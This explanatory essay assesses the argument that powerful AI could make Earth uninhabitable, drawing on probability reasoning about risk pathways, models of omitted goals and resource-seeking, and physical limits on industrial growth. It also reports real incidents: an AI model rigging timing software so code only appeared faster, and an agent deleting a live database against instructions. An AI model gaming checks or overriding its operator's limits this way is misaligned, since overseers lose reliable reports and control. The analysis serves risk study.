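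Sotala's four routes concern how AI becomes powerful, whereas Critch and Krueger's pathways begin once it is already powerful. Sotala also notes that the routes can contribute to one another, so they are not independent.

*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a later chapter by Sotala, covers alternatives at several stages, including how an AI becomes dangerously capable, when it might turn against humanity and how it acquires autonomy. A disaster that has to pass through several such stages needs at least one route to succeed at every stage. Suppose there are three stages with four routes through each, and every route independently has a 20 per cent chance of success. Each stage then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, and all three succeed with a probability of about 21 per cent. Treating the 64 possible combinations of routes as independent, each with a probability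 of 0.8 per cent, would give about 40 per cent. That is nearly double the correct figure, because many of the combinations share a route.

Yudkowsky has warned against the opposite mistake. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and so about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures Trump then had a 25 per cent chance, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

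One error was in the later probabilities. The fifth should be the chance of passing the fifth stage given that Trump has already passed four, which would probably make him a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought. Arbital adds that people often overlook ways around a stage and tend to give moderate probabilities, so anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. This is only one election, and the page concedes that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. But critics of the human fragility argument could make the same mistake. They could list building prepotent AI, deploying it, damaging the atmosphere and defeating every shelter as separate stages, give each 50 per cent, and arrive at about 6 per cent without evidence about any of them.

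People can also make the opposite mistake. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, TFD points out that slight overestimates of many alternatives can make almost anything look likely. If 20 independent pathways each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18 per cent, but somebody who guesses 3 per cent for each will get 46 per cent. TFD rarely sees anyone write out such a calculation. More often, people just say that the case is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate. Critch and Krueger's fifth step also argues from many pathways without giving figures, although this does not show that they overestimated anything.

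Another forum post, *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, tries to allow for dependence. Its author expects people to build a very large number of highly capable AI systems with highly correlated outcomes, but still raises the estimated chance of catastrophe from 5.25 per cent to about 25 per cent because there will be many opportunities for failure. Between five and six independent systems, each with a 5.25 per cent risk, would give the same estimate. Treating many correlated systems as a few independent ones is sensible in principle, but nobody has a good way to check how many to use.

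### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* applies the same arithmetic to survival. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity could survive. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI, and in a "cultural plateau", people ban it. If such AI does exist, people may survive through "alignment", because its goals keep it from destroying them, or through "oversight", because they can reliably detect and disable any system that tries to destroy them.

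They compare the four to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which has holes, so that a disaster occurs only when it gets through every slice. Let f₁ be the probability that the first layer fails, f₂ the probability that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. Then

P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄.

If each of the four layers has a 50 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. It rises to about 66 per cent if each layer has only a 10 per cent chance of working, and falls to 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. Destruction is therefore 6,561 times as likely in the pessimistic case as in the optimistic one. Cappelen and colleagues apply this ratio to survival instead, but the chances of survival, 34 and 99.99 per cent, differ only about threefold. "Destruction" here also includes near-extinction and a permanent loss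 of human autonomy, so these are not estimates of extinction alone.

They consider the optimist's figures unreasonable and conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 per cent. For example, someone who is 80 per cent sure of a plateau can put the chance below 5 per cent only if they are at least 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would work without a plateau.

Common causes matter here too, but now they make disaster more likely. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, in which case each layer works 90 per cent of the time, or incompetent, in which case each works 10 per cent of the time. Each layer alone then has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and multiplying those chances for four layers gives 6.25 per cent. But the chance that all four fail is the average of 0.01 per cent and 66 per cent, or about 33 per cent. If the first layer fails, humanity is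 probably incompetent, and the chance that the second works drops to 18 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for this, because each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed, but people can easily forget to lower their estimates for later layers. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, also argues that the relationships between the layers make destruction more likely than it first appears to someone who has no reason to favour one outcome over another.

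A different criticism is that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that the method therefore gives an upper bound on the risk, while the usual method of describing ways humanity could be destroyed gives a lower bound, and recommends combining the two. His example of a neglected story is a world with many superhumanly intelligent AI systems, where humanity might survive because some systems restrain the others, even though people cannot disable any of them.

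In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept that they have found an upper bound and are happy to add this as a fifth story. But they doubt the bound is much too high. They compare their approach to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons she might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may leave something out, but it would be odd if she stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

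An experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) suggests more caution. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the complete diagram attributed about 8 per cent of cases to "all other problems". Others saw a version that left out several of the main causes. Their figure should have been about 47 per cent, but it was only about 14 per cent. People hardly noticed what was missing, even though cars are far more familiar than extremely powerful AI. A list of pathways to extinction may likewise leave out the one that matters without readers noticing.

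In the human fragility argument, prepotent AI exists by assumption and people can no longer stop what it does, so the technical plateau, cultural plateau and oversight layers have already failed. Of the four original layers, only alignment remains, along with any stories missing from the list, such as AI systems that restrain one another. If those other stories are unlikely, the chance of destruction is close to the chance that alignment fails, however many pathways there are.

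## Is an Earth changed by AI like a planet picked at random?

Critch and Krueger can also reach their conclusion without counting pathways. They expect an arbitrary prepotent AI to be unsurvivable for the same reason that an arbitrary planet would be. Astronomers have confirmed more than 6,000 planets around other stars and know of none where a person could live without equipment. If AI left the Earth in a condition that was as if picked at random from all those a planet can have, extinction would be almost certain. But the Earth starts out habitable, and what AI does to it will depend on the AI's purpose.

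### What share of possible Earths could people live on?

Suppose people need 12 conditions, each of which holds in 80 per cent of the possible future states of the Earth. If the conditions are independent, all 12 hold in 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, of the states. If they always hold or fail together, all 12 hold in 80 per cent. On real planets the conditions are partly related. For example, water is liquid only within a certain range of temperature and pressure, so planets with liquid water are more likely than others to have a bearable temperature and pressure.

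The share also depends on how one counts the states. Suppose that atmospheres can contain between one part per million and 100 per cent carbon dioxide, and that people can breathe those with up to 1.5 per cent. If every percentage point counts equally, people can breathe about 1.5 per cent of these atmospheres. If every tenfold increase counts equally, which is a common way to plot the concentration of a trace gas, they can breathe about 70 per cent. Nothing in physics or logic makes one way of counting correct. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand described puzzles of this kind in 1889.

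The claim that most possible future states of the Earth are unsurvivable therefore has no definite meaning until someone says how much weight each state gets. If the weights are unrelated to what AI would do, the claim is no evidence of danger. If they are the probabilities that AI would bring about each state, the claim already means that extinction is likely, so it can't be a reason to believe that.

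Critch and Krueger partly recognise this when they write that the distribution from which the AI is drawn depends on safety work. Their formal thesis assumes no such work, but even without it the AI would not be a random draw, because people build AI to get something they want, whereas planets form from gas and dust whether or not they can support life.

Humans are the only species known to have transformed the Earth in a way that other species could not stop. Nearly every animal would die on a random planet, yet most bird species have survived humanity so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because the transformation is still going on and because people, unlike machines, need roughly the same air and temperatures as birds.

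### Drifting out of a habitable range

A habitable planet becomes uninhabitable only if its conditions change enough. The simplest model of aimless change is a random walk, in which a condition such as temperature starts in the middle of its survivable range and moves one step at a time, with an equal chance of going up or down. If each limit is 10 steps away, the condition is certain to reach one of them eventually, and takes 10², or 100, steps on average.

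The more conditions there are, the sooner one of them is likely to reach a limit. After 20 steps, a single condition has only about a 5 per cent chance of having reached one, but with 12 independent conditions, the chance that at least one has is about 48 per cent. The calculation is the same as for independent pathways and also assumes independence.

A condition takes far longer to reach a limit when a restoring force tends to return it to the middle. The table gives the average number of steps before a single condition reaches a limit. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real property of the Earth.

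| How the condition moves | Limits 10 steps away | Limits 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down with equal chance | 100 | 400 |
| 60% chance of moving back towards the middle | 630 | 39,800 |
| 70% chance of moving back towards the middle | 12,500 | 60 million |
| 60% chance of moving in one fixed direction | 48 | 100 |

The Earth does have processes that counteract change. RealClimate (2005), a website run by climate scientists, describes one that steadies the acidity of the oceans. Weathered rocks supply the sea with dissolved calcium and carbonate, which leave the water when calcium carbonate is buried on the sea floor. If the water becomes more acidic, more calcium carbonate dissolves before it can be buried, and the acidity gradually falls again. The oceans probably stayed near their present pH of about 8 even when the air held perhaps ten times as much carbon dioxide as now. But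 this adjustment takes thousands of years, so it protects the oceans only against slow changes. People are adding carbon dioxide over a couple of centuries, too fast for the process to keep up, and the oceans are becoming more acidic.

The Earth's long history of life may also owe something to luck. Toby Tyrrell (2020) simulated 100,000 planets whose climates had randomly chosen feedbacks, some stabilising and some not. He simulated each planet 100 times, with random disturbances, and each run covered three billion years. About 9 per cent of the planets stayed habitable in at least one run, but only one planet stayed habitable in all 100 runs. If the simulation is realistic, strong stabilising feedbacks make a planet much more likely to stay habitable but seldom guarantee it.

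People also restore environmental conditions, and much faster than natural processes do, as when they phased out CFCs. Prepotent AI would overpower those efforts, leaving only the slow natural processes and whatever the AI itself did to keep conditions steady.

The last row of the table is closest to what Critch and Krueger mean by changes that compound over time. An industry that releases the same waste every year pushes conditions in one direction, so doubling the safety margin only doubles the time it takes to use it up. A steady push is more dangerous than random drift, but it requires a reason why conditions would keep moving the same way. Several researchers have looked for that reason in how AI systems pursue goals.

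### Goals that leave something out

Critch and Krueger quote a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy. The factory does what its program requires, but the program omits something the owner cares about.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the problem more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He argued that when a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those remaining variables, the result may be terrible for them.

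This happens because the variables trade off against each other. Suppose an AI divides 100 hectares between solar panels and wheat, and its goal counts only electricity. The best plan has no wheat, even though the goal does not penalize wheat. Giving wheat a very small weight in the goal does not change the plan, as long as each hectare is still worth more with panels. If wheat could grow just as well underneath the panels, the AI would have no reason to remove it, so Russell was right to write "often" and not "always".

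A forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, argues that the claim can hold even for modest goals. An AI that must make as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over the world's industry. An AI that must make only an ordinary number can also have a reason to seek control, because factories break down and supplies run short. If it scores better the closer it stays to its target, it benefits from reducing these fluctuations by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. This incentive may be weak, because once a factory almost always meets its target, taking over the world can improve the AI's score only slightly, and an attempt might fail.

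In Russell's best-known environmental example, from *Human Compatible* (2019), people ask an AI to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It invents a catalyst that makes the sea react rapidly with the air and restores the water's pH, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everybody slowly suffocates. Losing a quarter would not suffocate everybody. A breath at sea level would contain about as much oxygen as a breath in Mexico City does today, and people could live there until almost half the oxygen was gone. The example still shows how an AI can do what it was asked and cause disaster by changing something that nobody mentioned.

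### A theorem about omitted variables

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which this kind of omission is certain to do harm. Its model describes the state of the world with L numerical attributes, one for each thing a person cares about, and higher values are always better. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and limited resources keep them from all being at their maximum at once. The person gives a robot a fixed goal that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world gradually and eventually does as well on its goal as the limits allow.

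One of their examples is a system that recommends videos or articles. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of these four numbers, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only the first two in the system's goal because they are easier to measure.

In an invented example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards its goal, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four numbers are 5, so someone who tested the system briefly would see only improvement. The total then falls. The system does best on its own goal when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a total of only 14.1.

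The loss in this example is small because no attribute can fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases with a much lower floor. For any level of value, however terrible, the robot will end up below it if two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (In the paper, the set of possible states with at least a given value must always be compact, roughly meaning closed and limited in extent.)
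- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition holds, for example, if people value each further gain in an attribute less than the last, while each gain requires giving up more of everything else. The result doesn't depend on how the robot searches for improvements.

This partly supports the human fragility argument. Oxygen can in principle fall to zero, and no gain elsewhere could make up for its loss to people. But the theorem applies to survival only if oxygen competes with the robot's goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute uses up the same limited resources, so that reducing any of them leaves more for the goal. Leaving oxygen in the air takes no resources away from a widget factory unless the factory has a use for the oxygen or for whatever produces it. In the model, more of every attribute is also better, whereas people need a temperature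 that is neither too high nor too low. Replacing temperature with "closeness to the ideal temperature" would fix this, but the model would then imply that a comfortable climate always takes resources away from the robot's goal.

The theorem gives no time scale, and it assumes that the robot can reach the best possible result. It also concerns value in general rather than survival in particular, so a goal that included everything people need to survive but omitted art and friendship could lead to a bleak world where people survive.

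Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain on its goal is a real gain. Or people can keep updating the goal to include whatever matters most at the moment, provided that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. In their model, doing both eventually produces the best possible world. Prepotence does not completely rule out the second method, since people might still steer a change they can no longer stop. But that method would be a poor safeguard if the AI changed the Earth faster than people could understand the changes.

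*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats the omission of values as one step in a longer argument. According to this argument, people will specify their values imperfectly, and an AI with a slightly wrong goal will have reasons to take apart its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Two further premises are that people depend on those surroundings to live and that restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. The paper takes no position on whether the argument is true. It argues that a model would need several complicated features to test the argument properly, and might then be too difficult to analyse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is simple enough to prove things about partly because it leaves out how an environment supports people and how an agent might get around restrictions.

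### A model of resource use

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) ask whether a powerful AI would leave people alone if it were indifferent to them. They divide the universe into regions, and in each region the AI can act or do nothing. Some actions need or produce resources. The AI adds up the value it places on the final state of every region and follows the available plan with the highest total.

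A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that may use some resources at first but causes no permanent loss of them, such as building solar panels that later return the energy used to make them. Suppose the AI does not care what happens in the region where people live. If a cheap lunch there would provide resources that let the AI achieve more elsewhere, then every best plan involves taking them. An AI that cares a little about the region still interferes whenever what it gains elsewhere is worth more, by its own standards, than the most it could lose in the region.

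Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The AI wants as many ones as possible, though it values some regions more than others. It can permanently destroy a bit to get a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. As long as there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. If it does care about the region, it destroys some bits and turns most of the others into ones. People in the region lose their surroundings in both cases, unless they also want ones.

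Some critics argued that space contains so many resources that a powerful AI would have no reason to disturb people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that resources elsewhere don't make the Earth's resources useless, and that an AI would leave the Earth alone only if taking its resources used up more than it gained. They cite estimates that sunlight delivers around 10 million joules to each square metre of land per day, and that living matter holds around 100 million joules per square metre on average. Burning everything alive would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An AI seeking energy would gain far more over time by collecting sunlight on the land than by burning the forests, but covering the land with panels would also destroy them.

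Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model assumes an AI that effectively knows everything and always finds the best plan, and that the real world has no separate regions. The second simplification matters here because the AI's actions in one region of the model can affect another only through the resources it gains or uses, so a factory in one region can never poison the air in the next. The model therefore supports the claim that an indifferent AI would take what people need, but it cannot represent pollution. If anything, that makes it too optimistic about an AI that stays out of the human region.

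### Penalties for side effects

If nobody can list everything that an AI's goal should protect, one solution is to discourage the AI from changing anything unnecessarily. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares the difficulty of making such a list to the "frame problem", an old puzzle in AI about how to deal with everything that an action might affect. Designers can't write a separate penalty for each bad effect, but with a general penalty for unnecessary changes, they would only have to specify what the AI should do.

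In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed comparing how the world would probably be with the AI to how it would probably be if the AI had never existed. The AI would lose points if the two differed too much. An AI built to make paperclips would then make a few more but avoid anything disruptive. They recognised that an AI under such a penalty might do nothing useful, and suggested ways to permit the specific effects that people want.

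In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a more precise measure, called relative reachability. Let R(x) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the AI can reach a state x from where it is now, and let R₀(x) be the same number if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss over all N states:

(1/N) × Σ max(0, R₀(x) − R(x)).

If the AI breaks a vase, it can never again reach any state in which the vase is whole. If states with an intact vase make up half of all states and were fully reachable before, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty for moving a chair is almost zero, because the AI can move it back. The measure does not need a list of fragile or valuable objects.

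Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation. They gave an agent additional goals, which could be random, and penalised it for actions that changed how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. In small grid worlds, this prevented many kinds of damage. In 2020 Turner and other colleagues got good results with only one randomly generated additional goal in SafeLife, a more complicated game of growing patterns.

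Neither method became a standard part of training large AI systems. Both compare an action with doing nothing, and it is much harder to work out what would have happened without the action in an economy than on a grid. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected the general idea to remain hard to implement robustly. The methods also suit prepotent AI badly, because its impact is enormous by definition. A strict penalty that worked would prevent an AI from becoming prepotent. That may well be the penalty's best use, but it would not show how to make a prepotent AI safe.

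Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes a different solution, a machine that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Such a machine would generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know. Russell cites Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), who showed that a machine can learn something about people's preferences from the state of the world when it starts work. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. By the same reasoning, an AI could learn about people's preferences from the present Earth, since people live in its air and at its temperatures, even though they did not arrange the air to suit themselves.

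### Real systems are not random draws

Developers have mostly taught AI systems from human examples and judgements. Large language models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing on physiology, ecology and atmospheric chemistry, and then from people's ratings of their answers. A system trained this way knows far more about what people need than one with a randomly chosen goal would, and it is much more likely to act as if those needs matter.

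Economists have long studied a similar problem in employment. No contract lists everything an employee must not do, but most employees still know not to dump waste in a river. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), people fill the gaps by considering what their community thinks is wrong, and AI will need tools to do the same. Human writing is full of such judgements, so language models at least have material to learn them from.

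But training also includes automatic scoring. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports Russell's view that models trained with "verified rewards", such as points for solving a problem correctly, pursue an objective relentlessly. In June 2025 METR, which tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to speed up a program, for example, it changed the timing software so that the program only appeared faster. In another set of tasks it cheated less than 1 per cent of the time, probably because it could not see how METR would score it. A month later, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin after he had told it not to change anything. He recovered the data.

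Sienicki and Sienicki warn against automatically blaming such failures on the objective, because an AI may also learn the wrong behaviour or carry out a good instruction badly. The o3 case fits Russell's account, since the score measured speed but not whether the timing was honest. The Replit case fits it less well, because Lemkin's instructions covered his database and the agent failed to follow them.

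Both systems did most of what people wanted and went wrong in one particular way, which is very different from behaving at random and considerably weakens the comparison with an arbitrary planet. The two cases also show that training on human data does not reliably protect things that nobody measures, though neither involved the physical environment, and people could correct both. Human goals do not reliably protect the environment either. The companies that made CFCs wanted to sell refrigerators and needed living customers to buy them, but CFCs still damaged the ozone layer.

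The goals that people are likely to give powerful AI could still require enormous changes to the Earth. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell considers using AI to give everyone a standard of living that people in rich countries would find respectable. He calculates that this would take almost a tenfold increase in the world's economic output, and notes that output per person last grew that much between 1820 and 2010. An AI with this goal would have good reason to keep people alive, but it might also run far more industry than exists today, with by-products that nobody had considered when setting the goal.

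## How could machine industry make the Earth unsurvivable, and how fast?

Waste heat from a world economy ten times its present size would not overheat the planet. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, but so far the amount is tiny. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun, roughly 6,000 times as much. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap another 2.7 watts per square metre.

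Waste heat becomes dangerous only if energy use grows enormously. The same is true of several other pathways, though some need much less growth.

### Waste heat

A planet settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much heat as it receives, and a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Let F be the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, Q the waste heat, and T₀ the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C). The warming in Balbi and Lingam's model is then

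T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1].

Producing waste heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take 60 times present energy use. This formula, which ignores feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, gives a warming of only 0.7 °C. Climate scientists' best estimate, which includes feedbacks, is that doubling carbon dioxide would trap nearly 4 watts per square metre and warm the Earth by 3 °C. On that basis, the 2.4 watts per square metre of waste heat in this example would warm it by about 2 °C.

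The table extends both calculations. All its figures are illustrative, and those that include feedbacks are especially uncertain at the high end, because feedbacks may strengthen or weaken as the planet warms.

| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks | Time at 2.3% growth a year | Time if use doubles yearly |
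|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1% | 0.7 °C | 2 °C | 180 years | 6 years |
| 200 times | 3% | 2 °C | 6 °C | 230 years | 8 years |
| 400 times | 7% | 5 °C | 12 °C | 260 years | 9 years |
| 1,000 times | 17% | 11 °C | Possibly a runaway greenhouse | 300 years | 10 years |

A runaway greenhouse is possible in the last row because 40 watts per square metre of waste heat would bring the total to the limit of about 280.

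The times are when the heat output would reach each level. The temperature would lag behind because the oceans take decades or longer to warm fully. This delay matters less as the heat increases. At 40 watts per square metre, the top 100 metres of the ocean would at first warm by about 4 °C a year.

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that waste heat would rival sunlight in less than two hundred years if energy use kept growing as fast as it was then. In 2008 the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimated that waste heat would warm the planet by about 10 °C in 350 years. His estimate is close to the 11 °C that the formula gives, without feedbacks, for growth of 2 per cent a year, which multiplies energy use about a thousandfold over that period.

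Balbi and Lingam considered two thresholds for habitability. The first is 6 °C of warming, which caused a worldwide collapse of biodiversity in one set of simulations. The second, about 42 °C, would produce a "moist greenhouse", in which water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and escapes to space. They found that a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth in energy use, even at a rate of only about 1 per cent a year. More efficient machines that cut waste heat to a tenth would postpone each threshold by only about 100 years at 2.3 per cent growth, and by just over three years if energy use doubled yearly.

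All these dates depend on growth continuing. *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), a blog post on Chaisson's paper, notes that even if everyone used energy at the much higher American level, waste heat would be only about a third of a watt per square metre. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen since the 1970s, which suggests that people's demand for energy levels off. Demand from machines that build more machines might not level off.

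*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) predicts that heat will become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI could first reduce total waste heat by making industry more efficient, but that an AI economy no longer limited by humans would then use up the savings and overshoot. They also claim that the Earth already sheds heat at nearly its maximum capacity. This is misleading, because the planet radiates more heat as it warms, and present waste heat would have to grow about a thousandfold to reach the limit. That would take centuries at historical growth rates. It could happen within decades only if AI made industry grow much faster than it ever has.

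An industry this large would also need a new source of energy. The world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would last about 80 years at present rates, but only about six years if consumption doubled every year. By then the extra carbon dioxide would trap about 3.5 watts per square metre, and waste heat would add more than 2. Waste heat matters more when growth is fast, because it depends on current energy use, while carbon dioxide accumulates. To expand much further, the industry would need advanced nuclear reactors, a great deal of sunlight, or fusion power stations, which nobody has yet built.

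### Solar panels, sunshades and factories in space

Solar panels add heat to the Earth because they are usually darker than the ground beneath them and so reflect less sunlight. The added heat is only part of what they absorb, since the Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add 0.3 joules of heat for each joule of energy they supplied, since the Earth reflects 30 per cent of its sunlight. Real panels turn about 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, which raises the figure to 1.5 joules. A nuclear power station releases about 3 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. The real figure for solar power depends on location, since panels darken a bright desert much more than a forest or the sea.

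The more serious problem is the amount of land that solar power would need. A solar farm, including the gaps between its panels, produces on average about 10 watts per square metre of land. Matching the world's present energy use would take about 2 million square kilometres, which would easily fit in the Sahara. Eight times present use would take an area equal to all the world's cropland, and about 65 times would take all the land that is not under ice. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach those levels in three and six years. Packing the panels edge to edge would delay each by about two years, and floating panels could cover the sea.

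Machines would probably start with deserts, where sunlight is strong and they would meet no opposition. Most people would starve if machines took all the farmland, but a thousand people can feed themselves from two or three square kilometres of good land, so extinction would require the machines to take almost all the land that can grow food. An AI might leave some inconvenient valleys alone for a long time if it took land wherever that was easiest, but not if it had a use for every square metre.

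Reflecting sunlight could offset waste heat for a while. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put enough particles into the upper atmosphere to block about 3 watts of sunlight per square metre at its peak, and cooled the planet by about half a degree. A permanent layer of similar thickness would roughly cancel the waste heat from 60 times present energy use. At 6,000 times, waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Keeping the temperature steady would then mean blocking the Sun completely, and the sky would be too dark for crops long before that point. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow from 60 to 6,000 times the present level in less than seven years.

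Moving industry into space would keep its waste heat away from the Earth if the machines used the energy there. Energy beamed down to the surface would warm the planet like any other added heat. Zhu and Zhu point out that cooling is difficult in a vacuum because heat can leave only as radiation. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need more than a square kilometre of panels. Launching the data centre would also release heat, so the Earth would benefit only after the move had avoided more heat than the launch released.

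Very large industry in space could still ruin the Earth's climate. Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?* reports a calculation by the physicist Ian Marius Peters that a complete swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, near the Earth's orbit, would heat the planet by 140 °C. A partial swarm beyond Mars might limit the warming to 3 °C. Even a modest swarm would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. A swarm between the Earth and the Sun would instead cool the planet, by several degrees if it blocked even a few per cent of the sunlight.

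### Poisons, water and oxygen

The atmosphere weighs about 5 million billion tonnes, so it greatly dilutes most pollution. Air containing 0.1 per cent carbon monoxide kills people within hours. Raising the whole atmosphere to that level would take about 5 trillion tonnes of the gas, over 300 times the weight of the fossil fuel people burn in a year. Carbon monoxide also turns into carbon dioxide within a few months, so it would hardly accumulate.

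If a compound lasts for decades and does harm at one part per billion, only about 5 million tonnes would be enough to reach that level throughout the atmosphere. The chemical industry already makes more than 2 billion tonnes of products a year. Such a compound would not have to poison anybody directly. CFCs damaged the ozone layer at less than one part per billion, and another compound might reduce the fertility of people or crops so slowly that nobody noticed for a generation. Nobody knows of a substance now spreading through the air that could cause human extinction, and most industrial chemicals break down, wash out or do little harm at such low levels. The danger therefore comes mainly from new, untested compounds.

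Fresh water would run short sooner than most other things. People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, mostly for farming, and the world's rivers carry about 40,000 to the sea. A tenfold increase in withdrawals would take nearly all of that flow, although industry can reuse water or cool its machines with seawater or no water at all. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours, so a household solar panel could supply drinking water for a small village near the coast. Irrigation needs far more water, since a tonne of grain takes around 1,000 cubic metres. A shortage could destroy most farming but is unlikely to kill everyone by itself.

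Oxygen is the least likely of these needs to fail. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Burning a tonne of carbon uses 2.7 tonnes of oxygen, and burning the hydrogen in the fuel uses some more. Burning 10,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon, a high estimate of all there is, would therefore use about 30,000 billion tonnes of oxygen, or 2.5 per cent of the supply. Oxygen's share of the air would fall from 20.9 to about 20.4 per cent, which would reduce the oxygen in each breath by about as much as climbing a 200-metre hill does.

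Burning fossil fuels would remove little of the air's oxygen. Plants produced that oxygen over hundreds of millions of years while their remains were being buried, and nearly all the buried carbon is scattered thinly through rock, with only a tiny part in coal, oil and gas. Burning these fuels would also raise carbon dioxide to nearly 0.5 per cent of the air, about twelve times the present level, and the resulting heat would be far more dangerous than the loss of oxygen. Machines could in principle remove oxygen by combining it with iron or other minerals, but there is no obvious industrial reason to do so on the necessary scale.

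### Which pathway needs the least growth?

The table ranks the pathways by how large industry would have to become. Like the calculations above, these are rough illustrations.

| Pathway | Scale needed, compared with today | Time if industry doubles yearly | Could some people survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting gases that poison, trap heat or destroy ozone | Perhaps no growth at all | Perhaps none | Depends on the gas |
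| Solar farms equal in area to all cropland | 8 times | 3 years | Yes, unless machines also take the remaining land |
| Water use equal to the flow of all rivers | 10 times | 3 years | Yes, with energy to desalinate seawater |
| Solar farms on all ice-free land | 65 times | 6 years | Very few, if any |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 12 °C | 400 times | 9 years | Probably, in the coolest regions |
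| Carbon dioxide from all fossil fuel | 1,000 years of present burning | 9 to 10 years | Probably, in the coolest regions |
| Waste heat that causes a runaway greenhouse | 1,000 times | 10 years | No |
| Loss of half the oxygen | More fuel than exists | Not possible by burning fuel | Few |

Some pathways make others worse. A hotter climate increases the demand for cooling, which uses more energy and releases more heat. Clearing forests for solar farms releases the carbon in the trees. Blocking sunlight to cool the planet reduces the output of solar panels, so the machines would have a reason to switch to nuclear power, which produces more waste heat.

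Almost all of these pathways have the same cause, continued industrial growth. If industry stops growing at five times its present level, most of them never begin, and if it grows past a thousand times, several happen within a few years of each other. Having many pathways matters mainly because the fatal one that requires the least growth sets the limit on how much growth people could survive. Long-lasting gases are the exception, since their danger depends more on what industry makes than on how much.

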